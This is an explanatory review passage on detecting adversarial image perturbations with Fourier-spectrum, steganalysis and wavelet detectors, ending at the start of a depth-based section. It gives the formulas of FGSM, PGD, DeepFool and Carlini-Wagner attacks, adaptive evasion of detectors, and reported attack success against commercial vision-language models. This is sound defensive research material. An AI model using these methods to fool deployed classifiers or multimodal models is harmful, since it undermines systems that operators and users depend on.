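# Detecting adversarial image perturbations from frequency spectra and estimated depth, and how the detectors fare against adaptive attacks

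## Adversarial perturbations and the task of detecting them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. A person who compares the altered image with the original usually sees no difference, or at most a little noise. Some researchers train models to resist such changes. Others leave the model as it is and screen its inputs with a detector, which labels each image as clean or adversarially perturbed. One family of detectors examines the image's frequency spectrum, which describes how much of the image is broad, gradual variation and how much is fine detail. Another estimates how far each part of the scene is from the camera and checks whether that depth map is consistent with the rest of the image. Critics of both approaches argue that an attacker who knows about the detector can compute a perturbation that fools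 the detector as well as the model.

The early work concerned classifiers, which sort images into fixed categories, but vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, share the weakness. In 2026 Nie, Zhang and colleagues, in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, reached an average success rate of 77.1% against ten commercial models, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, reached up to 97% on a group that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fooling such models doesn't require a new method, since Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled deployed models with techniques known for years.

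### Definition and perturbation budgets

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) define an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to a clean image x but has a different label, so that C(x′) ≠ C(x), where C(x) is the label that a classifier gives to x. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted, which is harder, if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance.

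Attackers mostly measure how close a perturbed image is to the original with one of three distances, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images, treated as lists of numbers. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. None of these distances matches human perception exactly.

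Under the L∞ measure, the perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker can change each colour value in an image. Digital images usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most eight steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested most of their models at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and at 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Both budgets have become customary. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, first compared attacks at budgets from 2 to 128 steps, then used 16 or fewer in their further experiments, reasoning that people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all.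 Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is too small a change for anyone to see.

### Why pixel values give little away

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why such small changes have any effect. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation η shifts the output by w·η, where w is the vector of weights. If the attacker sets each element of η to +ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative, every term in the sum is positive. The total shift is then ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. Because n grows with the image while ε stays fixed, the shift can be large even when ε is small.

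A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In a linear model, moving each value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the output shifts the output by about 590 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only about one and a half weights, if all the weights are equally large, because the contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and their training experiments fit this. A network trained on images with random noise still mislabelled 86.2% of adversarially perturbed handwritten digits, while a similar network trained on adversarially perturbed digits mislabelled 17.9%.

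The harm comes from how thousands of tiny changes line up with the model's weights, and someone looking at the pixels cannot see that alignment. A detector receives only x′, so it cannot subtract the original image to isolate the perturbation. The faint irregular texture in x′ could also come from a cheap sensor or file compression. A filter that flags noisy images would catch many grainy night photographs, and a list of known noise patterns would not help much because the pattern depends on the image as well as the model. Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) note in *SpectralDefense* that the changes seem random at the pixel level but may be systematic in another representation of the image. The detectors in dispute are attempts to find such a representation, or a property of the scene that the perturbation disturbs as a side effect.

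### How attackers compute perturbations

Most attacks start from the model's loss, J(x, y), which is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability for an image x. The gradient ∇ₓJ indicates whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise the loss. Attackers compute it with the same procedure used to train the network.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

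x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full budget. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired label and subtracts instead of adding. The method is crude and takes little computation. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, it roughly halved Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet photographs, even at the smallest budgets.

The same team's basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

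x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }

If a pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, Clip sets it to the nearest value within ε. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 in each iteration, and their rule for the number of iterations gives ten when ε is 8.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, uses the same update but can begin from a random point inside the budget:

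x₀ = x + random noise within ε,  xₜ₊₁ = Π{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }

Here Π is the projection back onto the set of allowed images, which is equivalent to clipping for an L∞ budget. Random starts let the attacker rerun the attack from different points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the loss levelled off at nearly the same value every time. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

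FGSM, BIM and PGD all take the budget as given and look for the most damage within it. Minimal-norm attacks turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that fools the model at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, pose it as

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) ≠ C(x)

For a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, where the sign of f decides the label, the answer is exact. The shortest way across the boundary is straight towards it:

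r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the approximation were exact, and repeats from the new point. With more than two classes, it steps toward the boundary that is nearest under the approximation. It stops as soon as the label changes, then enlarges the perturbation by 2% to move the image just past the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report perturbations about five times smaller than FGSM's, and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet.

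The Carlini-Wagner attack puts the size of the change and the success of the attack into one sum:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),  with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, before scores are converted to probabilities, and t is the class the attacker wants. While any other class scores higher than t, f is positive and the optimiser tries to reduce it. With κ = 0, f stops falling once t's score matches the highest score among the other classes. With a larger κ, f can keep falling until t leads by κ, which produces a more confident error but requires a larger change to the image. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the change. If c is too low, the label never changes, and if it is too high, the image changes more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found c by binary search. In their comparison of variants, they ran 20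 rounds of the search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, which is up to 200,000 gradient computations for one image, whereas FGSM needs one.

The difference between the two kinds of attack matters for detection. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped and tends to use its full perturbation budget, while DeepFool stops at the decision boundary. Good results on FGSM, BIM and PGD therefore show that a detector can handle the larger changes, but they are little evidence of how it handles the smaller ones.

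AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings, which Croce and Hein assembled because many published defences had passed weak tests. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The others are FAB, a minimal-norm attack, and Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. For 48 of 49 models from recent papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points.

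### Detection compared with robustness

A robust model gives the right answer in spite of the perturbation. The main way to get one is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulate as a contest. An inner step finds the perturbation within the budget that most raises the loss, and an outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on those worst cases:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over allowed δ of J(x + δ, y) ]

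Adversarial training gives partial protection against attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 89.7% of clean images and 59.5% of images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. The ImageNet model correctly classified 63.4% of clean images and 27.6% of attacked ones, with perturbations limited to half that size. Adversarial training also takes longer than standard training, because every parameter update first requires an attack.

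Detecting a perturbed image is less demanding than classifying it correctly, because the detector only has to identify tampering, not what the image shows. Developers can also add a detector to a finished model without retraining the model. Carlini and Wagner describe how researchers turned to recognising and rejecting perturbed images after failing to make models classify them correctly.

The usefulness of flagging an image depends on how the system can respond. A website that screens uploads can refuse the image. A face-recognition gate can ask for another photograph, which delays an honest visitor by a few seconds. A moving car can do neither because it still has to steer, but it can pass the flag to the planner, the software that chooses its path, which might slow the car or give more weight to radar. In all these cases, the detector replaces a wrong answer with no answer. That defeats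 an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer, but it may suit one who only wanted to stop the system from working.

### How to count a detector's errors

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator flags every image whose score exceeds a threshold. Fitting the detector or choosing that threshold is its calibration, which requires clean images and, in some designs, examples of known attacks. Suppose a test with 1,000 images of each kind gives these (invented) counts:

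| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbed images | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (called recall in some papers) is the share of perturbed images the detector flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags, here 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both, so either rate means little without the other.

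The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%. If three perturbed images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the perturbed image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, and the AUC is about 89%.

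AUC is convenient for comparing detectors but a rather poor guide to whether to deploy one, because it gives weight to thresholds that no operator would choose. Carlini and Wagner retested neural networks trained to detect perturbed images. These caught about 98% of attacks on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant wrongly flagging 40% of clean images, which few services could tolerate.

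Test sets also contain a far larger share of perturbed images than ordinary traffic does. Harder and colleagues, for instance, pair each successfully attacked image with its clean original, so half of the set is perturbed. In the table above, 900 of 950 flags are correct. On a service where one image in a thousand is perturbed, the same detector would flag 90 of the 100 perturbed images in a batch of 100,000, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Whether that is tolerable again depends on what a flag triggers.

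### What the attacker knows

A detector's true positive rate is always measured against a particular attacker, and much of the disagreement about detectors is about which attacker to assume. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three types of attacker.

The zero-knowledge attacker computes perturbations against the model without knowing that a detector exists. Any useful detector should catch this attacker, and most published detection rates describe this case. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead, which often works because perturbed images that fool one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the trained detector, including its parameters, and can search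 directly for an image that fools both the model and the detector. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence in order to defeat it.

White-box access to a model includes its internals and gradients, while black-box access is limited to inputs and, at most, outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of attacks on models that combine text with images or sound, counts 36 works out of 65 that assume black-box access and 16 that assume white-box access. Neither term specifies what the attacker knows about a detector. For example, an attacker who downloads an open model has all its weights but may not know that a company running the same model screens its images first.

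In principle, each of the three attackers can use any attack open to those with less access. Carlini and Wagner reason that if an attack with full access fails, an attack with less access will fail too. This holds for an ideal attacker, but real attacks can fail because, for example, a defence leaves the gradient close to zero or pointing in an unhelpful direction. Croce and Hein report results for a CIFAR-10 model that labelled 79.3% of clean images correctly. FAB, with full access to the model's gradients, did not lower that figure, and the two versions of PGD lowered it to 40% and 32%. Square Attack, which used only the output scores, lowered it to 20%.

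## The case for frequency-based detection

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves that differ in spacing and direction. The inverse transform recovers every pixel, so no information is lost, but broad shading and fine texture appear in different parts of the spectrum. Proponents of frequency-based detection argue that a change too faint and irregular to notice among the pixels may be easy to measure in the parts of the spectrum where the photograph itself has little energy.

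### Magnitude and phase

For one colour channel X of N by N pixels, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is

F(l, k) = Σₘ Σₙ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N),  with m and n running from 0 to N − 1

Here m and n are a pixel's row and column, and l and k are the numbers of cycles a wave completes down and across the image. The sum is large if the channel's brightness rises and falls in step with that wave. F(0, 0) is the sum of all pixel values. The finest wave the grid can hold switches between light and dark at every pixel, completing N/2 cycles. An index above N/2 stands for a coarser wave running the other way, so index N − 3 has the same spacing as index 3.

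Each coefficient F(l, k) is a complex number with a real part Re and an imaginary part Im, which together give a magnitude and a phase:

|F| = √(Re² + Im²),  φ = arctan(Im / Re)

The magnitude is the strength of the wave, and the phase is the position of its crests. Sliding a picture sideways, with the pixels that leave one side re-entering on the other, changes the phases but leaves every magnitude the same. This is useful for detection because an attack changes different places in different images, and a detector that uses magnitudes can work without locating the changes.

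The radius r = √(l² + k²), with indices above N/2 counted as negative, measures how fine a wave is. The squared magnitude |F|² is the wave's power.

### Why faint noise can stand out in the spectrum

In most photographs, brightness changes slowly across skies, walls and faces, so most of the power lies at small radii, and on average it falls roughly as 1/r². Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same expected power at every frequency. A faint layer of such noise is therefore negligible beside the image at low frequencies but may not be at high ones.

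Suppose a channel of 224 by 224 pixels has values between 0 and 1 with a variance of 0.06, and its power falls with spatial frequency r exactly as 1/r². If each pixel independently has an equal chance of going up or down by 8/255, the added noise has a variance of (8/255)², or about 0.00098, which is 1.6% of the channel's variance.

With suitable scaling, a channel's variance equals the total power of all its waves apart from F(0, 0). The noise has a variance of 0.00098 spread evenly over 224 × 224 = 50,176 frequencies, so each has a power of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. The image has power A/r² at each frequency, and these powers must add up to its variance of 0.06. The sum of 1/r² over the whole grid is about 32.9, so A is 0.06/32.9, or about 0.0018.

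| Radius | Image power | Noise power | Noise as share of the power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% |
| 50 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6% |
| 112 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 12% |

The noise is no stronger at radius 112 than at radius 10, but the image has about 125 times less power at radius 112. A single coefficient fluctuates too much to reveal noise that makes up 12% of the power, but a detector can combine all of the roughly 700 coefficients in a ring one unit wide at that radius, half of which duplicate the other half. A clean photograph of grass has far more fine detail than one of fog, so a fixed limit on high-frequency power would flag the grass. Designers instead fit their detectors to examples of clean and perturbed images.

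Real perturbations, unlike independent noise, depend on the image and interact with it, as Harder and colleagues point out. An attack that follows the model's gradient also need not spread its power evenly. The example shows only how a change that looks random in pixels could be regular in frequency. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) found evidence that some attacks do leave a regular trace. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, they compared 1,000 CIFAR-10 images before and after two of the attacks in AutoAttack. The average change to the pixels showed no obvious pattern, but the spectral changes together formed a clear one. Their comparison required subtracting the original images, which a working detector does not have.

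### SpectralDefense

In March 2021, Harder and colleagues published SpectralDefense, a simple detector. They trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and separately on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. They then perturbed copies of the test images that the network classified correctly, using FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The first three attacks had a budget of ε = 0.03, slightly under 8/255. They paired each copy that fooled the network with its original, which gave about 8,000 pairs for CIFAR-10 and 7,000 for CIFAR-100, and kept a fifth of the pairs for testing.

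To prepare an image for the detector, they transformed each of its three colour channels, discarded the phases and wrote out the magnitudes as a single list s of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The detector itself is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·s + b)))

The classifier has one weight in w for every magnitude, plus a constant b, and p is the estimated probability that the image is perturbed. Training adjusts the weights until p is close to 1 for perturbed images and close to 0 for clean ones. Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, so each detector was tested on the same attack that had produced thousands of its training images. On FGSM, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was nearly as accurate as logistic regression (97.8% against 98.1%), but a nearest-neighbour classifier reached only 72.5%.

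On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 99.7% for FGSM, 97.8% for BIM and 97.9% for PGD, but only 60.9% for DeepFool and 56.1% for Carlini-Wagner, not far above chance. The precision and recall that Harder and colleagues report imply that the BIM detector caught 93.5% of perturbed images and wrongly flagged about 6.5% of clean ones, while the DeepFool detector caught 53% and wrongly flagged about 40%. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with AUCs of 94% or more for the three fixed-budget attacks and 62% or less for the two minimal-norm attacks. When the detector used the phases of the input image instead of the magnitudes, it performed close to chance on all five attacks.

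Harder and colleagues also tested which frequencies matter by giving the detector one quarter of the spectrum at a time. For BIM, the two middle bands gave AUCs of 98.0% and 98.5%, while the outer bands gave 53.8% and 59.0%. The two middle bands together gave 98.7%, better than the full spectrum. They concluded that adversarial perturbations are mid-frequency rather than high-frequency, but this may be wrong. A row of 32 pixels has only 17 distinct frequencies, from 0 to 16 cycles, yet the bands run from 0 to 32, so they are probably positions in the transform's output. In the usual order of that output, the middle bands (positions 8 to 24) hold the highest frequencies, and the second half nearly mirrors the first. This would explain why the scores come in similar pairs, and it would agree with the noise example.

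The practical argument for this detector is that it needs only the image, whereas most other detectors use the internal values of the network under attack. A company could use it to screen uploads before passing them to a model that it rents and cannot inspect. The detector also needs little computation, since the fast Fourier transform processes an N by N channel in time proportional to N² log N.

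### Looking inside the network

Minimal-norm attacks change the pixels so little that the image's spectrum hardly changes, but they must change the values computed inside the network, or its output would stay the same. Harder and colleagues therefore built a second detector that applies the transform to feature maps, the grids of values that each channel of a network layer computes from the image. Much as with the first detector, they run clean and perturbed images through the network, transform the feature maps from several layers, join the results into one list and train a classifier on it. One version uses the magnitudes and the other the phases.

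Detecting DeepFool depends heavily on the depth of the layer. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 62.1% with magnitudes from the input and the first layer, 74.8% about halfway through the network, and 94.8% at the end. For BIM, the AUC was already 97.5% in the first layers. This fits the idea that a minimal-norm perturbation is nearly invisible at first and that the network amplifies it until it causes a misclassification.

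For the final detectors on CIFAR-10, Harder and colleagues combined six layers spread through the network. On CIFAR-100 they did the same for the three fixed-budget attacks, but used only the last activation layer for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The AUCs, in per cent, were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, magnitude | CIFAR-10, phase | CIFAR-100, magnitude | CIFAR-100, phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
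| FGSM | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.3 |
| BIM | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 96.7 |
| PGD | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 97.6 |
| DeepFool | 80.3 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 84.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 77.7 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 84.0 |

The phase detector, which they recommend, beat two leading rivals on all five attacks on CIFAR-10. One rival, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far an image's internal values lie from the average of the nearest class, allowing for the spread within that class. It scored 84.6% on both minimal-norm attacks. On CIFAR-100, however, magnitude did better than phase, and the Mahalanobis detector did better than either on the minimal-norm attacks, at about 95%. The advantage of phase on CIFAR-10 may also come partly from the choice of layers, since magnitudes from the last layers alone reached 94.8% on DeepFool, more than either six-layer detector. The evidence is stronger that feature maps contain a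 trace of minimal-norm attacks that the input image mostly lacks.

### AutoAttack and smaller budgets

A detector's results depend heavily on the perturbation budget, ε. When Harder and colleagues varied it, very small budgets fooled the network on only a few images, and those were hard to detect. Budgets close to 1 were easy to detect, but the distortion was obvious to anyone looking at the image. Defenders therefore hope that no budget is both large enough to fool the model and small enough to escape the detector.

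Lorenz and colleagues measured this trade-off a few months later with AutoAttack. They attacked wide residual networks, which are stronger classifiers than VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at five perturbation budgets, using a pretrained network for ImageNet. They dropped the phase features because they found magnitudes sufficient, and mostly replaced logistic regression with a random forest. They call the detector that uses only the input image "black-box" and the one that uses feature maps "white-box", so the terms describe the detector's access, not the attacker's. At ε = 8/255, they report that the input-image detector caught 100% of the perturbed images on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet.

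Those two figures count only misses. Lorenz and colleagues do not give false positive rates, but they do give the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a test set has equal numbers of clean and perturbed images,

F1 = 2 · TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for FPR gives the columns for clean images below, all for the input-image detector.

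| ε | CIFAR-10: attack succeeds | CIFAR-10: perturbed missed | CIFAR-10: clean flagged | ImageNet: attack succeeds | ImageNet: perturbed missed | ImageNet: clean flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 4% | 100% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 13% | 100% | 8.7% | 45% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 28% | 100% | 28.0% | 67% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 41% | 99.9% | 43.7% | 55% |
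| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 41% | 96.9% | 42.0% | 55% |

On CIFAR-10, shrinking the perturbation helps the attack evade the detector but makes it less likely to fool the network. Of these budgets, 1/255 gives the highest share of attacks that both fool the network and pass the detector (the success rate times the miss rate), at 11.3%. On ImageNet, the attack still succeeds on 99.9% of images at 1/255, where the detector flags clean and perturbed images about equally often. Even at 8/255, the detector flags nearly 30% of clean images. The feature-map detector does much better at 8/255, missing 1.3% of perturbed images and flagging about 5% of clean ones, but it misses 30.7% at 1/255.

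The result also applies mainly to one of AutoAttack's four attacks. In the standard mode, the attacks run in turn, and each receives only the images that the earlier ones failed on. Against an undefended network, the first attack, a version of PGD, succeeds nearly every time, so the test set consists mostly of PGD images. When Lorenz and colleagues ran the four attacks separately on CIFAR-10, the F1 score of the input-image detector was 94% and 91% for the two versions of PGD but only 64% for Square Attack and 60% for FAB, the minimal-norm attack. Using feature maps improved detection of Square Attack but not of FAB.

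RobustBench is a public ranking of robust models, and its best-known table uses AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) call this setting "unrealistically strong" because a simple detector would stop nearly all such images in practice. In their tests, AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner each fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network every time. The input-image detector missed none of the AutoAttack images, 53% of the DeepFool images and 43% of the Carlini-Wagner images. They worry that ranking models by such large perturbations holds back defences that would be useful against smaller ones. Their criticism is fair for attackers who use AutoAttack unmodified. But AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection, so its results do not show how detectable the best attack within the same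 budget would be.

Detection and adversarial training can also work together. Lorenz's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, retests SpectralDefense at length and places the method's input-image detector in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled this network on 27% of images, and the detector missed one in 300 of those, so fewer than one attack in a thousand got past both. DeepFool, which has no fixed limit on perturbation size, still fooled the network every time, and the detector missed 46% of its images.

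### Larger images

Most of the strongest results come from images of 32 by 32 pixels. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Raval and colleagues, 2021) tests a more elaborate detector on both small and large images. The detector takes the magnitude and phase of the Fourier spectrum and a map of local entropy, which measures how random the pixels around each point are. Instead of logistic regression, it uses a convolutional network whose filters span the image and all three kinds of feature at once, so it can learn how the features vary together.

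On CIFAR-10 this improved on the input-image version of SpectralDefense. The AUC rose from about 61% to 76.7% for DeepFool, from 56.1% to 68.3% for Carlini-Wagner and from 97.9% to 99.2% for PGD, and stayed above 99% for FGSM. Shah and colleagues also tested on 1,000 larger ImageNet photographs (299 by 299 pixels) from ten classes. Accuracy on these was 98.8% for FGSM and 96.7% for PGD, but only 51.8% for DeepFool and 50.7% for Carlini-Wagner, where guessing would give 50%. None of the three features did better on its own.

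Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the perturbations. A minimal-norm attack has to change the model's output by a certain amount, and in a larger image it can do so by changing many more pixels, each by less. The same result follows from the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, and a 299-by-299 photograph has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Relative to the brightness of the image, the average change was 3.6 times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for DeepFool and 15 times smaller for Carlini-Wagner. Shah and colleagues could not detect these attacks, so they tried to undo them with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the clean image. The classifier then labelled roughly 70% to 80% of the perturbed photographs correctly, depending on the attack.

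With a fixed budget, however, detection improves as images get larger. Lorenz and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to three sizes and attacked them with AutoAttack at 8/255. The input-image detector missed 11% of perturbed images at 32 pixels, 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128. It did not achieve this by flagging every image, since the false positive rate implied by the F1 scores stayed between 33% and 39%. A larger image has more coefficients in which to measure a perturbation of the same strength. The miss rate for DeepFool stayed near 50% at all three sizes.

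Shah and colleagues might have failed on DeepFool because a thousand photographs is a small set for training a neural network. Lorenz later tested this with about 44,000 ImageNet training images and 8,000 test images. The AUC for DeepFool was 50%, or chance, with input images. With feature maps it was at most 67%, far below the results on CIFAR-10.

The thesis also suggests that image size only partly explains the feature-map detector's performance. Lorenz trained networks to sort celebrity photographs into four hair colours. At 128 by 128 pixels, the detector still reached an AUC of 91% on DeepFool. With the same kind of classifier on ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and with a thousand classes, it reached only 53%. In another test on 32-pixel ImageNet images, he raised the number of classes from 50 to 100 to 250, and the AUC for DeepFool fell from 61% to 57% to 49%. One plausible reason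 is that with more classes, an image is usually close to some decision boundary, and crossing it takes only a slight change inside the network. The celebrity photographs differ from ImageNet in other ways too, so that comparison is only suggestive. The good CIFAR-10 results on minimal-norm attacks are therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform on classifiers with hundreds of categories.

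### Steganalysis and wavelets

The idea of detecting perturbations by their statistical traces predates SpectralDefense. Steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in files such as photographs, has long had tools for finding slight changes to pixel values. Someone who hides a message this way faces much the same problem as an adversarial attacker, because both must make changes that escape notice. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (March 2018) proposed applying steganalysis tools to adversarial perturbations, and no earlier attempt was known at the time. Three months later, *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a full detector. That paper appeared at a conference in 2019.

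Liu and colleagues start from the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related. Suppose a row of sky has the values 120, 121, 121, 122. Subtracting each pixel from the one before it gives −1, 0, −1. If an attack adds 1 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 1 from the others, the row becomes 121, 120, 122, 121, and the differences become 1, −2, 1. No single pixel looks wrong, but over a whole image such alternations become more common than they should be. Their smaller feature set, called SPAM, records how often each difference x follows a given pair of earlier differences z and y:

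M(x, y, z) = P( next difference is x | last difference was y, the one before was z )

The set includes only differences from −3 to 3, so there are 7³ = 343 such probabilities. Liu and colleagues compute them in eight directions, then average the horizontal and vertical ones together and the diagonal ones together, which gives 686 features. A larger set, the Spatial Rich Model, predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and counts patterns in the prediction errors, which gives 34,671 features.

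Steganalysis detectors, like Fourier detectors, suppress the content of the picture and examine the fine detail that remains. Subtracting neighbouring pixels removes whatever is constant and strengthens the finest waves, multiplying the power of a pixel-by-pixel alternation by four. Steganalysis features describe local sequences of values, however, while a Fourier magnitude describes one wave across the entire image.

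Liu and colleagues also weight the features by how likely an attack is to change each pixel. An attacker tends to change the pixels to which the model's loss is most sensitive. The defender does not know which wrong label the attacker wants, but can pick several labels at random, compute the gradient for each, and give more weight to patterns at pixels where the average gradient size is large. Like Harder and colleagues, they train a detector for each known attack. Since an operator will not know which attack to expect, they suggest running a set of detectors for the mainstream ones.

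Liu and colleagues' main argument for this design is that attackers who know about the detector cannot directly apply the method used to fool neural networks. Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that if a second neural network does the detecting, much the same method that fools the first can fool both. Liu and colleagues instead use hand-designed counts followed by a group of Fisher linear discriminants, each a weighted sum chosen to separate two groups of images. An attacker could still try an indirect method, such as training a neural network to imitate the detector and attacking the imitation.

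In March 2021, the same month as SpectralDefense, Tian and colleagues (2021) proposed looking for disagreement between two classifiers instead of a trace in the image, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*. The first classifier is the ordinary model. The second has the same structure but begins with a wavelet transform layer, which separates coarse from fine detail as a Fourier transform does but also keeps track of where in the image the detail lies. Because the second classifier learns from this transformed input, its decision boundaries differ somewhat from those of the first.

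Tian and colleagues argue that clean images usually lie well away from the boundaries, so moving a boundary slightly does not affect them. Adversarial perturbations tend to leave an image where the boundary curves sharply and a slight movement can change the answer. Their detector compares the two classifiers' confidence and flags the image if the gap exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, a clean photograph of a cat might get 95% for "cat" from the first classifier and 93% from the second. A perturbed copy might get 90% for "dog" from the first and 35% from the second, and the detector would flag it if the threshold were below 55 points.

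This design has an advantage over comparing magnitudes, because it does not require the perturbation to have a particular spectrum. But it depends on the attacker having fooled only one of the classifiers. Perturbed images often transfer between models, so some will fool both by accident, and an attacker who knows about the second classifier can target both. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later described an attack that did this against this detector and others.

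## The case for depth-based detection

The wavelet detector of Tian and colleagues compares two classifiers that perform the same task. A depth-based detector instead compares a model's labels with the estimated distance to each surface in the image. If the model labels part of the image as open road where the depth map shows a car-sized surface eight metres away, at least one of the two is wrong. Proponents of depth-based detection argue that a perturbation computed to change the labels will rarely change the depth to match. They also hope to avoid training on known attacks, since the geometry of a scene limits which labels and depths can occur together, whatever the attack. A designer could then set the detector's thresholds using only clean images.

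### How a network estimates depth from one image

Monocular depth estimation predicts each pixel's distance from the camera using a single image. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, call the problem ill-posed, because the image alone does not determine these distances. A toy car at two metres and a real one at thirty can cover the same pixels. A network has to rely on learned cues, such as the usual size of a car, how a road's edges converge, or how high in the image an object meets the ground.

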